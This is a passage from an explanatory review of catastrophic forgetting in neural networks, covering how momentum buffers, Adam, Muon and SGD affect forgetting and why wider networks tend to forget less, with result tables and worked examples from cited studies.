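| Optimiser and seed | Old task, buffer kept | Old task, buffer emptied | New task, buffer kept | New task, buffer emptied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, seed 23 | +0.100 | −0.275 | −0.218 | −0.412 |
| Adam, seed 21 | +0.080 | −0.036 | +0.040 | −0.911 |
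| Adam, seed 22 | −0.038 | −0.012 | −0.271 | −0.050 |

In the first two runs, emptying the buffer made the old task improve instead of getting worse, and it also helped the new task. In the third, keeping the buffer was better for both tasks. The stored gradients can therefore help or harm, depending on the state of the model. The authors chose these cases to illustrate the range of effects, so they do not show how often each one occurs.

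A longer experiment copied a model after 8, 32 and 64 updates on the news task and trained each copy for 32 more. It matched the step length only for the first of those 32 updates. Averaged over the three starting points, the copies with an emptied buffer ended with lower old-task loss in all six Adam runs. The mean improvement was 0.127 nats for Pythia and 0.267 for SmolLM2.

For Pythia, leakage fell by 0.227 nats and confusion rose by 0.100. Accuracy over the whole vocabulary rose by 6.3 percentage points, but accuracy between the two old answers barely changed. The reset mainly made the model more likely to give either old answer.

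The improvement is smaller when the copies have the same loss on the news task. At a news loss of 1.0, Pythia's old-task loss was 0.026 nats lower with the reset, about a fifth of the improvement after equal numbers of updates. At a news loss of 0.75, it was 0.004 nats higher, practically no difference. This suggests that much of the apparent gain arose because the reset copies had learned less of the new task, as with the invented networks A and B. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026), a study of a fine-tuning method that trains only small added matrices, compares methods at equal new-task performance for this reason.

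The causal evidence is therefore weaker than the replay results. Changing an update's direction by altering the stored gradients can clearly change how much the model forgets in that update. It is still unclear whether resetting momentum produces a lasting gain without impairing new learning, and the best-controlled comparison for Pythia provides little evidence that it does.

Ruscio and colleagues also limit their conclusions to classification with one-token answers, a single task order and learning rates chosen separately for each model, and they have not tested longer generated text. The 18 runs are not fully independent, because runs in a pair start from the same trained model and different seeds can share examples. The replays cover all six Qwen runs but only the first seven Pythia and SmolLM2 runs to finish, so the mix of models and answer types is uneven. Their models could forget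 a great deal even without momentum, so stored gradients are only one cause of the damage.

### Would a longer memory help?

Others argue that optimisers should retain gradients for longer. *Nested Learning* attributes forgetting partly to momentum's short memory, pointing out that with β = 0.9, the seven most recent gradients carry about half of the buffer's weight. Its example is a series of linear regression tasks with orthogonal gradients, in which the buffer gradually loses the old tasks' directions.

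Losing these gradients can cause forgetting only if the tasks overlap. If each task's loss depends only on its own direction, training on task 2 leaves the loss on task 1 unchanged, however short the optimiser's memory is.

With overlap, the benefit of a longer memory depends on how the optimiser uses it. A method can store old gradients to avoid moving along them, but momentum adds its stored gradients to the update. A buffer full of old-task gradients would keep pushing the weights in the direction of the last old-task updates. That might act as a weak rehearsal of the old data or carry the weights past the old minimum. The resets on Permuted MNIST suggest the second outcome at β near 0.99, since networks forgot less when the old buffer was cleared.

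The paper also proposes an optimiser, M3, that keeps a fast buffer and a slow one that it updates only at intervals. The paper presents M3 as a proof of concept and warns that the extra computation may make it hard to scale.

*The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier, 2024) offers experimental support for longer memory. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower average of gradients to Adam, typically with β = 0.9999. The slow average puts half of its weight on about the last 6,930 gradients, and the update weights it 4 to 10 times as heavily as the usual fast one. A language model with 1.3 billion parameters reached about the same loss after 101 billion tokens with AdEMAMix as after 197 billion with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The paper also reports that models trained with AdEMAMix forgot training data more slowly.

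These results conflict less with those of Ruscio and colleagues than they appear to, because the stored gradients come from different data. AdEMAMix models train on a stream from one large collection of text, so old and current gradients come from the same kind of data, and the model should remember text from that collection too. In the sentiment and news experiments, the harmful gradients came from the news task, and the model was supposed to remember the sentiment task.

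Ruscio and colleagues studied a buffer that keeps gradients for a few dozen updates, while AdEMAMix keeps them for thousands. If a model carried a slow average with β = 0.9999 from one task to the next, 99% of the old contents would remain after 128 updates, so gradients of the old task would dominate the average throughout an experiment as short as that of Ruscio and colleagues. It seems to be untested whether these gradients would protect the old answers or push the weights too far.

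The two groups disagree about what a gradient's age implies. Pagliardini and colleagues found that very old gradients can still be useful, which suggests keeping them. Ruscio and colleagues, who cite that work, argue that a stored gradient's age determines only its weight, and that whether it protects or harms the old task depends on its direction relative to that task's gradient when the optimiser applies it.

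### Blocking the harmful part of the buffer

If the damage depends on direction, an optimiser could check each part of the buffer against the old task before using it. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* proposes a rule that does this. At each step, the rule computes the gradient of the loss on examples the model already answers correctly, then multiplies it by the momentum buffer, weight by weight. A negative product means that moving the weight would raise the loss on those examples, so the rule leaves that weight unchanged for the step.

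Suppose the buffer holds (2, −1, 3) for three weights and the old-task gradient is (1, 1, −1). Their elementwise products are 2, −1 and −3. An ordinary momentum step with learning rate η would raise the old loss by about −η × (2 − 1 − 3) = 2η. With the mask, only the first weight moves, and the old loss falls by about 2η.

The researchers tested the rule on the language model Qwen2.5 1.5B, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. They trained the model on the questions it got wrong and counted how many of these it learned and how many others it forgot. The table shows the results for SGD with β = 0.9.

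| Question set | Learned, ordinary | Forgot, ordinary | Learned, masked | Forgot, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 50.3% | 51.3% | 60.2% | 0% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 36.5% | 70.1% | 65.5% | 0% |
| Science (ARC-C) | 80.6% | 17.9% | 89.8% | 0% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 75.4% | 28.3% | 88.2% | 0% |

The masked model learned more in every case, so its retention does not come from weaker learning. But the researchers measured the zero forgetting rates on the same questions they used to calculate the mask. When they held back some of the already mastered questions and tested the model on those, it forgot 10.9% of the general-knowledge questions and 11.6% of the medical ones, compared with 26.0% and 50.4% after ordinary training. The method also needs old data during training, which the usual definition of catastrophic forgetting rules out, and must compute an extra gradient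 from that data.

The check against the old task seems essential. MoFO, an earlier method, updates only the weights with the largest momentum values and does not use old examples. In the same paper's comparison, the model forgot 20.3% of the general-knowledge questions after training with MoFO and 21.4% after ordinary training.

The mask keeps or discards each weight's buffer entry as a whole. If the older gradients in an entry outweigh the recent ones, the rule discards both, even though the recent ones might have protected the old task. Separating them by age would require the optimiser to store several buffers, as AdEMAMix and M3 already do for other reasons.

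## Do Adam and Muon forget more than SGD?

Small networks generally forget more when trained with Adam than with SGD, even when they learn the new task equally well. Muon, a newer optimiser, caused more forgetting than Adam in language models pretrained with Adam, but less in a small image classifier. There appears to be no fair comparison of either Adam or Muon with SGD on a large language model.

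### How the two optimisers change the step

Besides $m$, the decaying average of past gradients $g$ that plays the role of a momentum buffer, Adam keeps a second average for each weight, $v$, of the squared gradients:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

The hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ cancels the size of the gradient. If one weight has a steady gradient of 10 and another a steady gradient of 0.1, plain SGD moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about $\eta$ per update. The same learning rate, such as 0.001, can therefore produce updates of very different sizes in Adam and SGD. RMSProp, an older optimiser, uses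 the same division but no momentum.

This rescaling can make the first steps on a new task unusually large. Suppose that by the end of task 1 a weight's gradients have shrunk to about 0.01 and mostly cancel each other out, and that the gradient is then a steady 1 on task 2. With the usual settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v$ is still small from task 1, so Adam moves the weight by $3\eta$ at the first update and $6.5\eta$ at the twelfth, before the steps shrink again.

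Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once. It keeps a momentum matrix $M$, which is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1 and uses the result as the update:

$$M \leftarrow \beta M + G, \qquad M = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, UV^\top$$

For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of a pattern with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), which has strength 4, and a pattern with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which has strength 2. Muon sets both strengths to 1, which gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). A weak pattern in the gradients therefore gets as much movement as a strong one. Adam's first update from the same gradient would have a 1 in all four places. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) note in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* that developers have used Muon to pretrain models with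 up to a trillion weights.

### Four measures of forgetting

In 2021, Ashley and colleagues made the first formal comparison of how much forgetting modern optimisers cause. They tested plain SGD, SGD with momentum of 0.9, RMSProp and Adam on shallow networks that learned from one example at a time.

Two of their tests used images, either MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothes. Each test had two tasks with two classes each, and the network learned them in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, with no input identifying the current task. Each phase ended only when the running accuracy stayed at 90% for five steps in a row.

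The other two tests came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In Mountain Car, the program drives an underpowered car up a hill, and in Acrobot it swings up a two-part pendulum. The program's behaviour was fixed, and the network only had to predict the expected total reward from each situation.

The researchers scored forgetting in four ways, including retention and relearning. Retention is accuracy on task 1 after the network has mastered task 2. Relearning compares how long the network took to master task 1 the first and second times. A network that needed 600 steps the first time and 200 the second relearned three times as fast, so it had kept something from task 1 even if its retention was zero.

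The other two measures compare pairs of examples, $a$ and $b$. Activation overlap multiplies the values of the network's $n$ hidden units for the two examples and averages the products:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i(a)\,h_i(b)$$

Robert French proposed an earlier version in 1991, on the theory that networks forget because different inputs use the same units. Pairwise interference is the change in the error on $a$ after one update on $b$. For a small step of plain SGD, this is approximately $-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$, the same inner product of gradients that predicts the damage from one training step on a new task. Both pairwise measures work at any point in training, so they also suit Mountain Car and Acrobot, which have no separate tasks to retain or relearn.

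### Where the rankings disagree

| Test | Measure | Least forgetting | Most forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Retention | RMSProp, by a wide margin | Adam did poorly |
| MNIST | Relearning | Plain SGD | Adam did poorly |
| MNIST | Activation overlap | SGD with and without momentum | Adam, then RMSProp |
| MNIST | Pairwise interference | Plain SGD, then RMSProp | Adam and SGD with momentum |
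| Mountain Car | Activation overlap | SGD with momentum | Adam |
| Mountain Car | Pairwise interference | SGD with momentum and Adam | Plain SGD |

RMSProp had the best retention on MNIST but the second-highest activation overlap, so overlap alone can't explain forgetting. SGD with momentum had very little overlap on MNIST but a lot of interference. Its overlap was the highest of the four optimisers on Acrobot and the lowest on Mountain Car.

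On Fashion-MNIST, retention was below 0.1% for every optimiser, so it could not separate them. Relearning still could, and it showed the same pattern as on MNIST. A study that reported only retention would have found RMSProp far ahead on MNIST and no differences on Fashion-MNIST.

Ashley and colleagues counted how often each optimiser came first or second across all the tests and measures. Plain SGD did best and Adam did worst, and they recommend SGD without momentum wherever forgetting is likely. The mastery rule makes this stronger evidence than most, because Adam's poor scores can't come from having learned the new task better. But the networks were small and stopped training at 90% accuracy, well short of what they could reach on MNIST. The researchers also chose each learning rate for speed over all four phases. Learning rate strongly affected both retention and relearning, so an optimiser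 that forgot a lot at its fastest setting might have forgotten less at a slower one.

In their momentum sweep on MNIST, lower momentum improved both retention and relearning, and no value beat plain SGD at relearning. Momentum had a much larger effect than in Ratcliff's 1990 check, which he ran only to confirm that his conclusions held with and without it. The choice of optimiser mattered more than its settings. The best scores of SGD with momentum were only about as good as the worst scores of RMSProp.

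### When the tasks come round again

In *How Weight Resampling and Optimizers Shape the Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Frati, Traft and colleagues (2025) found a case where Adam ended ahead of SGD. They pretrained a small convolutional network on Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 examples of each. During pretraining they repeatedly reset the output layer to new random weights, which helps a network adapt to new classes. They then trained the network on 100 new characters in sequence, one image at a time, and repeated the sequence for several epochs.

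| | SGD with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after one epoch | 65.5% | 28.0% |
| Accuracy after three epochs | 76.7% | 85.8% |

Only the first row measures catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense, because the old data return from the second epoch and the scores then also depend on how fast the network relearns. Even the first row mixes learning with forgetting, so Adam's 28.0% could mean that it forgot most characters or that it never learned them well. The loss on each new character did fall less and less as the sequence went on, which fits the second explanation. In the plotted runs, both optimisers had a learning rate of 0.0008, which doesn't give them equal steps.

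The loss on individual characters is more informative. In one experiment, Frati and colleagues froze everything except the output layer. With SGD, the loss on a character dropped while the network trained on it and then slowly rose. With Adam, it kept falling for many updates after training on that character ended, especially at a low learning rate. SGD also used a momentum of 0.9 but showed almost none of this continued drop, so momentum alone doesn't explain it.

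They suspect that the average of squared gradients is the cause. This average resembles the Fisher information, which estimates how strongly each weight affects the network's predictions. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method for reducing forgetting, uses the Fisher information to hold important weights in place. Adam does something similar when it divides by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, since weights with large past gradients take smaller steps. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, half of the average's weighting falls on about the last 690 gradients. At 15 training images per character, that covers about 46 characters, whereas momentum of 0.9 puts half its weighting on the last seven gradients.

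The experiments don't test this explanation, but the RMSProp results from 2021 offer some support. RMSProp keeps the same average of squared gradients as Adam but has no momentum, and it had by far the best retention on MNIST. Averaging over fewer steps made its retention worse. If the explanation is right, the rescaling can protect old tasks, and Adam's momentum undoes some of that protection.

When the whole network was free to change, Adam's behaviour was much less orderly. The loss on each character rose after training on it. Early in the second epoch the losses jumped again, especially for some parts of the sequence, then recovered before the network had seen those characters a second time. Frati and colleagues say they don't know why.

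### Equal learning on the new task

In a small test in *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-layer MLP on Fashion-MNIST to 88.7% accuracy. They then used reinforcement learning to train it for 20 epochs to tell odd digits from even ones, and tested it on Fashion-MNIST again. The optimisers learned the digit task almost equally well, all reaching between 96.5% and 98.8% accuracy.

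AdamW kept 16.7% accuracy on the clothes, standard Muon kept 40.8%, and SGD with momentum kept noticeably more than either. SGD therefore still forgets less than Adam when learning is nearly equal, at least in a small network.

But no change to the optimiser came close to solving the problem. The best variants of Muon, which reshape the singular values more gently, kept between 48% and 54%. Penalising how far the weights moved did little, and one such method kept only 18.1%. Training on stored examples of clothes alongside the digits kept 86.6%. A method that feeds the network random noise and penalises any change from the outputs it gave before the digit training kept 86.4%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that retention depends on checking what the network does, and that limiting how its weights move is not enough.

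They avoid drawing conclusions about large models from SGD's good result. One learning rate suits every layer of a tiny network, but the layers of a large model have weights and gradients of very different sizes, and plain SGD cannot adjust for that. They left SGD out of their experiments on large vision-language models.

Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, included SGD in their tests of small language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small (124 million weights) and Pythia-70M (70 million) on four kinds of new text: Python code, mathematical questions, music and chat. They then measured the loss on educational web text, which the models had seen in pretraining. They compared the optimisers at the same loss on the new data, so that each had learned it equally well. For each optimiser, they tried 11 learning rates and reported the run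 that forgot least among those that reached this loss. A badly chosen learning rate is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between optimisers.

| Model | Optimiser | Old-data loss before | Old-data loss after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | AdamW | 3.142 | 3.304 | 0.162 |
| GPT-2 small | Muon | 3.144 | 3.409 | 0.265 |
| GPT-2 small | SGD with momentum | 3.185 | 3.310 | 0.125 |
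| Pythia-70M | AdamW | 3.528 | 3.811 | 0.283 |
| Pythia-70M | Muon | 3.515 | 4.111 | 0.596 |
| Pythia-70M | SGD with momentum | 3.631 | 3.783 | 0.152 |

Muon forgot 1.6 times as much as AdamW on the first model and 2.1 times as much on the second, although it had forgotten less than AdamW in the test with clothes and digits. Adding a sharpness-aware step to Muon, similar to the one that helped in pretraining, cut its forgetting by up to 16% on GPT-2 small but had almost no effect on Pythia-70M.

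SGD's loss on the old data rose least, but Geetika and colleagues mark its runs as not comparable because they started from a clearly weaker model, which had less to forget. The final losses are slightly better evidence. On Pythia-70M, SGD started 0.10 above AdamW and finished 0.03 below it, with the same loss on the new data. This weakly suggests that SGD forgets less, though differences between the starting models could also explain the result.

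### Switching optimisers between pretraining and fine-tuning

Geetika and colleagues attribute part of Muon's forgetting to a mismatch between optimisers, because they pretrained the models with AdamW and then switched to Muon. But their description of the set-up is inconsistent. They write that all runs began from one model pretrained with AdamW, yet the starting losses differ between optimisers. If each optimiser had already trained its own copy further, the switch was smaller than they describe.

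Qu and colleagues tested the mismatch directly by pretraining two models of 561 million weights on the same text, one with each optimiser, and fine-tuning both on Wikipedia articles. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, on held-out articles.

| | Fine-tuned with Adam | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained with Adam | 14.95 | 15.13 |
| Pretrained with Muon | 14.84 | 14.38 |

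Each model did best with the optimiser that had pretrained it. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of solution each optimiser tends to reach. They work this out for a simple regression problem, using a simplified Adam that takes only the sign of each gradient. Suppose two weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ have to satisfy $3w_1 + 4w_2 = 25$. Starting from zero, the simplified Adam ends at about 3.57 for both weights, the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible, while Muon ends at 3 and 4. Both solutions fit the data exactly, but they give a network different structures, and further training with the other optimiser may damage the structure that pretraining produced.

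Perplexity on new articles doesn't measure forgetting, so they tested that separately with Llama 2-7B, which has 7 billion weights and was pretrained with Adam. They fine-tuned it on mathematical problems and then tested it on five sets of common-sense questions. They left out question sets on which the model forgot almost nothing. They also used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices.

| | Mathematics after fine-tuning | Common sense after fine-tuning |
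|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 63.5% |
| All weights, Adam | 61.7% | 56.8% |
| All weights, Muon | 57.4% | 55.4% |
| LoRA, Adam | 59.6% | 57.7% |
| LoRA, Muon | 59.6% | 56.9% |

When all the weights could change, Muon learned less mathematics and still forgot more, so the gap in forgetting would probably have been wider if both methods had learned the same amount. With LoRA, the two learned equally well and Muon still forgot more, but only by 0.8 points, which could be chance with three seeds per method.

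How far the weights moved explains the result for full fine-tuning but not the one for LoRA. When every weight could change during training on mathematics or code, Muon turned the weights away from their original direction 5.6 to 7.4 times as much as Adam did, by a measure based on the angle between the original and trained weights. With LoRA, Muon turned the weights less than Adam did but caused no less forgetting.

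All of these measurements of forgetting in language models started from weights originally trained with Adam, so they can't separate the effect of Muon itself from the effect of switching to it. The missing experiment is to fine-tune a Muon-pretrained model once with Adam and once with Muon, and compare how much it forgets when both runs have learned the new task equally well. If the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers is the main cause of the difference, the model should forget more with Adam.

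## Do wider networks forget less?

Wider networks forget less in most experiments that train only briefly on each task. In the best-known study, widening small image classifiers cut their average forgetting by 28% on rotated digits and 21% on photographs, and the wider networks also learned new tasks slightly better. Extra depth did not help. The reason width helps is less clear, because the study measured its three proposed causes as width changed but did not vary them separately.

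### Widening the layers

In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained MLPs with two hidden layers on Rotated MNIST, and WideResNets on Split CIFAR-100. A WideResNet is a convolutional network in which a single factor multiplies the number of channels in the layers. The main experiment used ten-layer WideResNets with factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

The researchers trained every network for five epochs per task, with a momentum of 0 on the digits and 0.8 on the photographs. They tried a grid of hyperparameters for each network and kept the best result, so that no single setting would favour one width. They averaged the scores over five random seeds.

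| Benchmark | Width | Average accuracy | Average forgetting | Learning accuracy | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 32 units | 65.9% | 36.9 | 95.5% | 91.2% |
| | 128 units | 70.8% | 31.5 | 96.0% | 93.4% |
| | 512 units | 72.6% | 29.6 | 96.4% | 94.1% |
| | 2,048 units | 75.2% | 26.7 | 96.6% | 94.0% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | Factor 1 | 47.1% | 37.3 | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| | Factor 2 | 49.7% | 34.9 | 82.9% | 83.6% |
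| | Factor 4 | 53.8% | 33.8 | 83.9% | 84.4% |
| | Factor 8 | 59.7% | 29.4 | 87.5% | 84.8% |

Learning accuracy rose with width on both benchmarks, so having learned less cannot explain why the wide networks forgot less. On Rotated MNIST, better learning accounts for only 1.1 points of the 9.3-point gain in average accuracy, and lower forgetting accounts for the rest. On Split CIFAR-100, the two contributed about equally, but this estimate is rough because learning accuracy varied by four to six points between runs. Under joint training, the extra width added only about three points on either benchmark, so most of its advantage appeared only when the networks learned the tasks one after another.

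Each doubling of width removed about 1.7 points of forgetting, but going from 32 to 2,048 units raises the number of weights from about 26,500 to 5.8 million.

Guha and Lakshman (2024) ran a similar test in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, using Rotated MNIST and much wider networks with one hidden layer. Forgetting fell from 37.7 points at 32 units to 31.2 at 2,048 and 26.6 at 32,768, or roughly one point per doubling. The last doubling, to 65,536 units, did not reduce it further. On a rotated version of Fashion-MNIST, the same 2,048-fold increase in width reduced forgetting only from 46.0 to 44.6 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the data.

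### Wide and shallow against deep and narrow

Widening a network also adds weights, so the reduction in forgetting could come from size alone. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by comparing wide, shallow networks with narrow, deep ones that had similar numbers of weights.

| Benchmark | Network | Weights | Average accuracy | Average forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 2 layers of 512 units | 670,000 | 72.6% | 29.6 | 94.1% |
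| | 8 layers of 256 units | 664,000 | 70.4% | 32.1 | 94.8% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 10 layers, factor 8 | 3.72 million | 59.7% | 29.4 | 84.8% |
| | 16 layers, factor 4 | 3.24 million | 50.1% | 37.0 | 85.1% |
| | 28 layers, factor 3 | 3.58 million | 49.4% | 36.2 | 84.7% |

The three convolutional networks were almost equally accurate after joint training, but the widest was about ten points more accurate after the task sequence. The gap on Rotated MNIST was only about two points.

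The same group's *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* found that width reduced forgetting in every type of network tested. When Mirzadeh and colleagues deepened MLPs from two layers to eight, forgetting rose and learning accuracy barely improved.

Their explanation for the effect of depth is that gradients grow as they travel back through the layers. Each layer multiplies the gradient by its weight matrix. Let $s_l$ be the length of the loss gradient with respect to the output of layer $l$. In a network with $K$ ReLU layers,

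$$s_l \le s_K \times \Lambda_{l+1} \times \Lambda_{l+2} \times \cdots \times \Lambda_K$$

where $\Lambda_i$ is the largest singular value of layer $i$'s weight matrix, the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If every $\Lambda_i$ were 1.2, six extra layers would triple the upper limit. Larger gradients move the weights further from the old solution.

The measurements on Rotated MNIST are consistent with this. The largest singular values were all above 1, and during task 5 the first-layer gradient was almost three times as large in the eight-layer network as in the two-layer one. Widening the network left this gradient about the same or made it smaller.

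The formula only sets an upper limit, which the researchers acknowledge becomes too loose to be useful as layers are added. Guha and Lakshman found that forgetting rose between one and three hidden layers on two of their four datasets, but fell beyond four layers on three of the four. They attribute the fall to gradients shrinking with depth (vanishing gradients), which made the deepest networks learn less and left them less to forget. Depth made little difference in the long sequences with recurring classes that Lesort and colleagues used.

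### Width against stored examples

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which stores some old examples and mixes them into later training. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the benefits of replay and width, using a replay buffer of 125 digits for Rotated MNIST and 100 photographs for Split CIFAR-100. The narrow networks in the table have 32 units or a width factor of 1, and the wide networks have 2,048 units or a width factor of 8.

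| Network | Rotated MNIST: forgetting | Rotated MNIST: average accuracy | Split CIFAR-100: forgetting | Split CIFAR-100: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 36.9 | 65.9% | 37.3 | 47.1% |
| Narrow with replay | 34.6 | 68.9% | 24.7 | 51.6% |
| Wide | 26.7 | 75.2% | 29.4 | 59.7% |
| Wide with replay | 24.6 | 78.6% | 18.8 | 63.8% |

On Rotated MNIST, widening reduced forgetting more than four times as much as replay did. On Split CIFAR-100, replay reduced forgetting more than widening did, but it raised average accuracy by only 4.5 points, compared with 12.6 for widening. Replay's accuracy gain was smaller because the narrow network learned new tasks less well with replay. By the formula that links average accuracy, forgetting and learning accuracy, the narrow network's learning accuracy was at most about 75% with replay, compared with 81% without it.

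The benefits of widening and replay are nearly additive. On Rotated MNIST, widening alone reduced forgetting by 10.2 points and replay alone by 2.3, while together they reduced it by 12.3.

A buffer this small uses far less memory than the extra width. The 125 digits take up about 98 kilobytes, and the wide MLP's 5.8 million weights about 23 megabytes at four bytes each. The researchers warn that widening a network is an inefficient way to reduce forgetting.

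Replay has a clearer advantage in language models. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of different sizes on educational web text, then fine-tuned them on mathematics until all reached the same loss. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. Penalizing any change in the model's predictions for pretraining text reduced forgetting much more than size did, and mostly eliminated it. In a separate test on a model with 205 million weights, text the model generated itself worked about as well as the real pretraining text. Size here means the total number of weights, so these results don't isolate width.

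### Capacity is not enough

Larger networks may forget less because they have spare capacity, meaning room to store something new without overwriting something old. Marek and colleagues show that capacity can limit what a model learns without forgetting. They pretrained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 tokens per weight, and fine-tuned it on Spanish. Even with the penalty, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without that loss.

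But a network with plenty of capacity can still forget. Mirzadeh and colleagues illustrate this with two models that can represent exactly the same functions:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x) = v \cdot (Ux)$$

The first model is linear in its input $x$. The second is a network with two layers of weights, $U$ and $v$, and no non-linear function between them, so it is also linear in $x$. The matrix $U$ has $h$ rows, one for each hidden unit. Suppose every input of task 1 is orthogonal to every input of task 2, and both models fit task 1 perfectly.

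Training the linear model on task 2 changes $w$ only along the inputs of task 2. These changes have no effect on the outputs for task 1, so forgetting is exactly zero. In the two-layer network, the changes to $U$ are harmless for the same reason, but both tasks use $v$. If training changes $v$ by $\Delta v$, the loss on task 1 rises by

$$\frac{1}{2n}\left\|X_1 U^\top \Delta v\right\|^2$$

where $X_1$ contains the $n$ inputs of task 1, one per row.

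For example, let task 1 be the input (1, 0) with target 1, and task 2 the input (0, 1) with target 2. Both models start as $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, which is right on task 1 but gives 1 on task 2. The linear model learns task 2 by raising its second weight from 1 to 2, which leaves its output for task 1 at 1. The two-layer network has one hidden unit and starts with $U = (1, 1)$ and $v = 1$. Training raises both $v$ and the second entry of $U$ until their product is 2, so each reaches about 1.41. Because $v$ also multiplies the output for task 1, that output rises from 1 to about 1.41.

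A second hidden unit can greatly reduce forgetting. Suppose one unit starts by responding only to $x_1$ and the other only to $x_2$, with both entries of $v$ at 1. Training on task 2 then changes mainly the second unit, and the output for task 1 rises only to about 1.04. Forgetting could be far greater if both units responded to both inputs, so extra width can reduce forgetting but isn't guaranteed to. This is consistent with the proof, which shows that forgetting is certain when $h \le n$, provided that $v$ changes and the hidden units respond to task 1 in independent ways.

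The example shows that forgetting depends on how gradient descent changes the weights as well as on what the model can represent. It also suggests that a narrow layer near the input could be a bottleneck. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this on Rotated MNIST with MLPs that had three hidden layers. With 64 units in every layer, average forgetting was 37.2 points. Widening only the third layer to 1,024 units left it at 37.2, and widening only the second reduced it to 36.9. Widening only the first reduced it to 29.8, and widening all three reduced it to 27.8.

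The first layer reads 784 pixels, so widening it added 815,000 weights, compared with 124,000 for the second layer. Some of the advantage of widening the first layer could therefore come from the extra weights. But in another comparison, adding weights elsewhere didn't reduce forgetting. When the first two layers had 256 units each, widening the third from 64 to 1,024 units nearly doubled the number of weights, and forgetting went from 32.8 to 33.6.

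### Are the gradients closer to orthogonal?

Mirzadeh and colleagues offer three "potential explanations" for the benefit of width: more orthogonal gradients, sparser gradients and weights that move less during training. For each, they derive a formula showing how the property would limit forgetting, then measure the property in networks of different widths. All three properties changed together as the networks widened, so these correlations can't show which of them reduced forgetting, or whether any did.

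The first explanation builds on the inner product of the two tasks' gradients, $g_1$ and $g_2$, which determines the damage from one small step. If

$$|g_1(w_a) \cdot g_2(w_b)| \le \epsilon/\eta$$

for all weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ that are no more than one step apart, then a step on task 2 raises the loss on task 1 by at most $\epsilon$.

The researchers measured the angle between the gradient of task 1 after training on task 1 and the gradient of each later task after training on that task. The angles were closer to 90 degrees in wider networks.

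This measurement doesn't quite match the formula, because the formula compares the two gradients at almost the same weights, and here the weights are at least one task of training apart. The gradients are also small at the end of training, when the forgetting has already happened, and the angle between them doesn't measure their length.

The number of weights alone would not explain the result either. The narrowest MLP has 26,500 weights, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions are typically within half a degree of a right angle. If gradients behaved like random directions, wider networks could hardly do better.

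### Are the gradients sparser?

A sparse gradient has many entries equal to zero. If the gradient of task 2 is sparse, a step changes few weights and should disturb task 1 less. Let $b$ be the largest entry of task 1's gradient near the current weights, ignoring signs, and let $G$ be the largest entry of task 2's gradient. Then

$$L_1(w - \eta g_2) - L_1(w) \le \eta\, b\, G\, \|g_2\|_0$$

where $\|g_2\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in $g_2$. The version in the paper omits $G$, so it holds only when no entry of the gradient is larger than 1.

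Mirzadeh and colleagues measured sparsity using the gradient of task 2's loss after the network had learned task 1 and before it started task 2. They plotted the sizes of the gradient's entries and found that more of them were close to zero in wider networks.

The formula counts only exact zeros, though, not entries close to zero. A gradient of length 1 spread evenly over 26,500 weights has entries of about 0.006, while one spread over 5.8 million weights has entries of about 0.0004. The second gradient looks sparser in such a plot, but it still changes every weight. The plots therefore don't show whether a gradient changes only a few weights or changes many slightly.

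Guha and Lakshman provide more direct evidence that changing fewer shared weights reduces forgetting. In one Rotated MNIST experiment, each hidden unit had only a 10% chance of being active for any given task, and inactive units neither computed nor changed, so two tasks shared about 1% of the units. At a width of 16,384, average forgetting was 0.2 points, compared with 27.9 when every unit was active. But the experiment imposed this sparsity, and the network has to be told which task it is doing at test time to use the right units. The result shows that sparse changes can prevent forgetting, but it doesn't show that widening a network makes its changes sparse.

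### Do the weights move less?

The third explanation covers a whole task instead of one step. Let $w_{t-1}$ be the weights at the end of task $t-1$ and $w_t$ the weights at the end of task $t$, and let $D_t$ be the distance between them. Then

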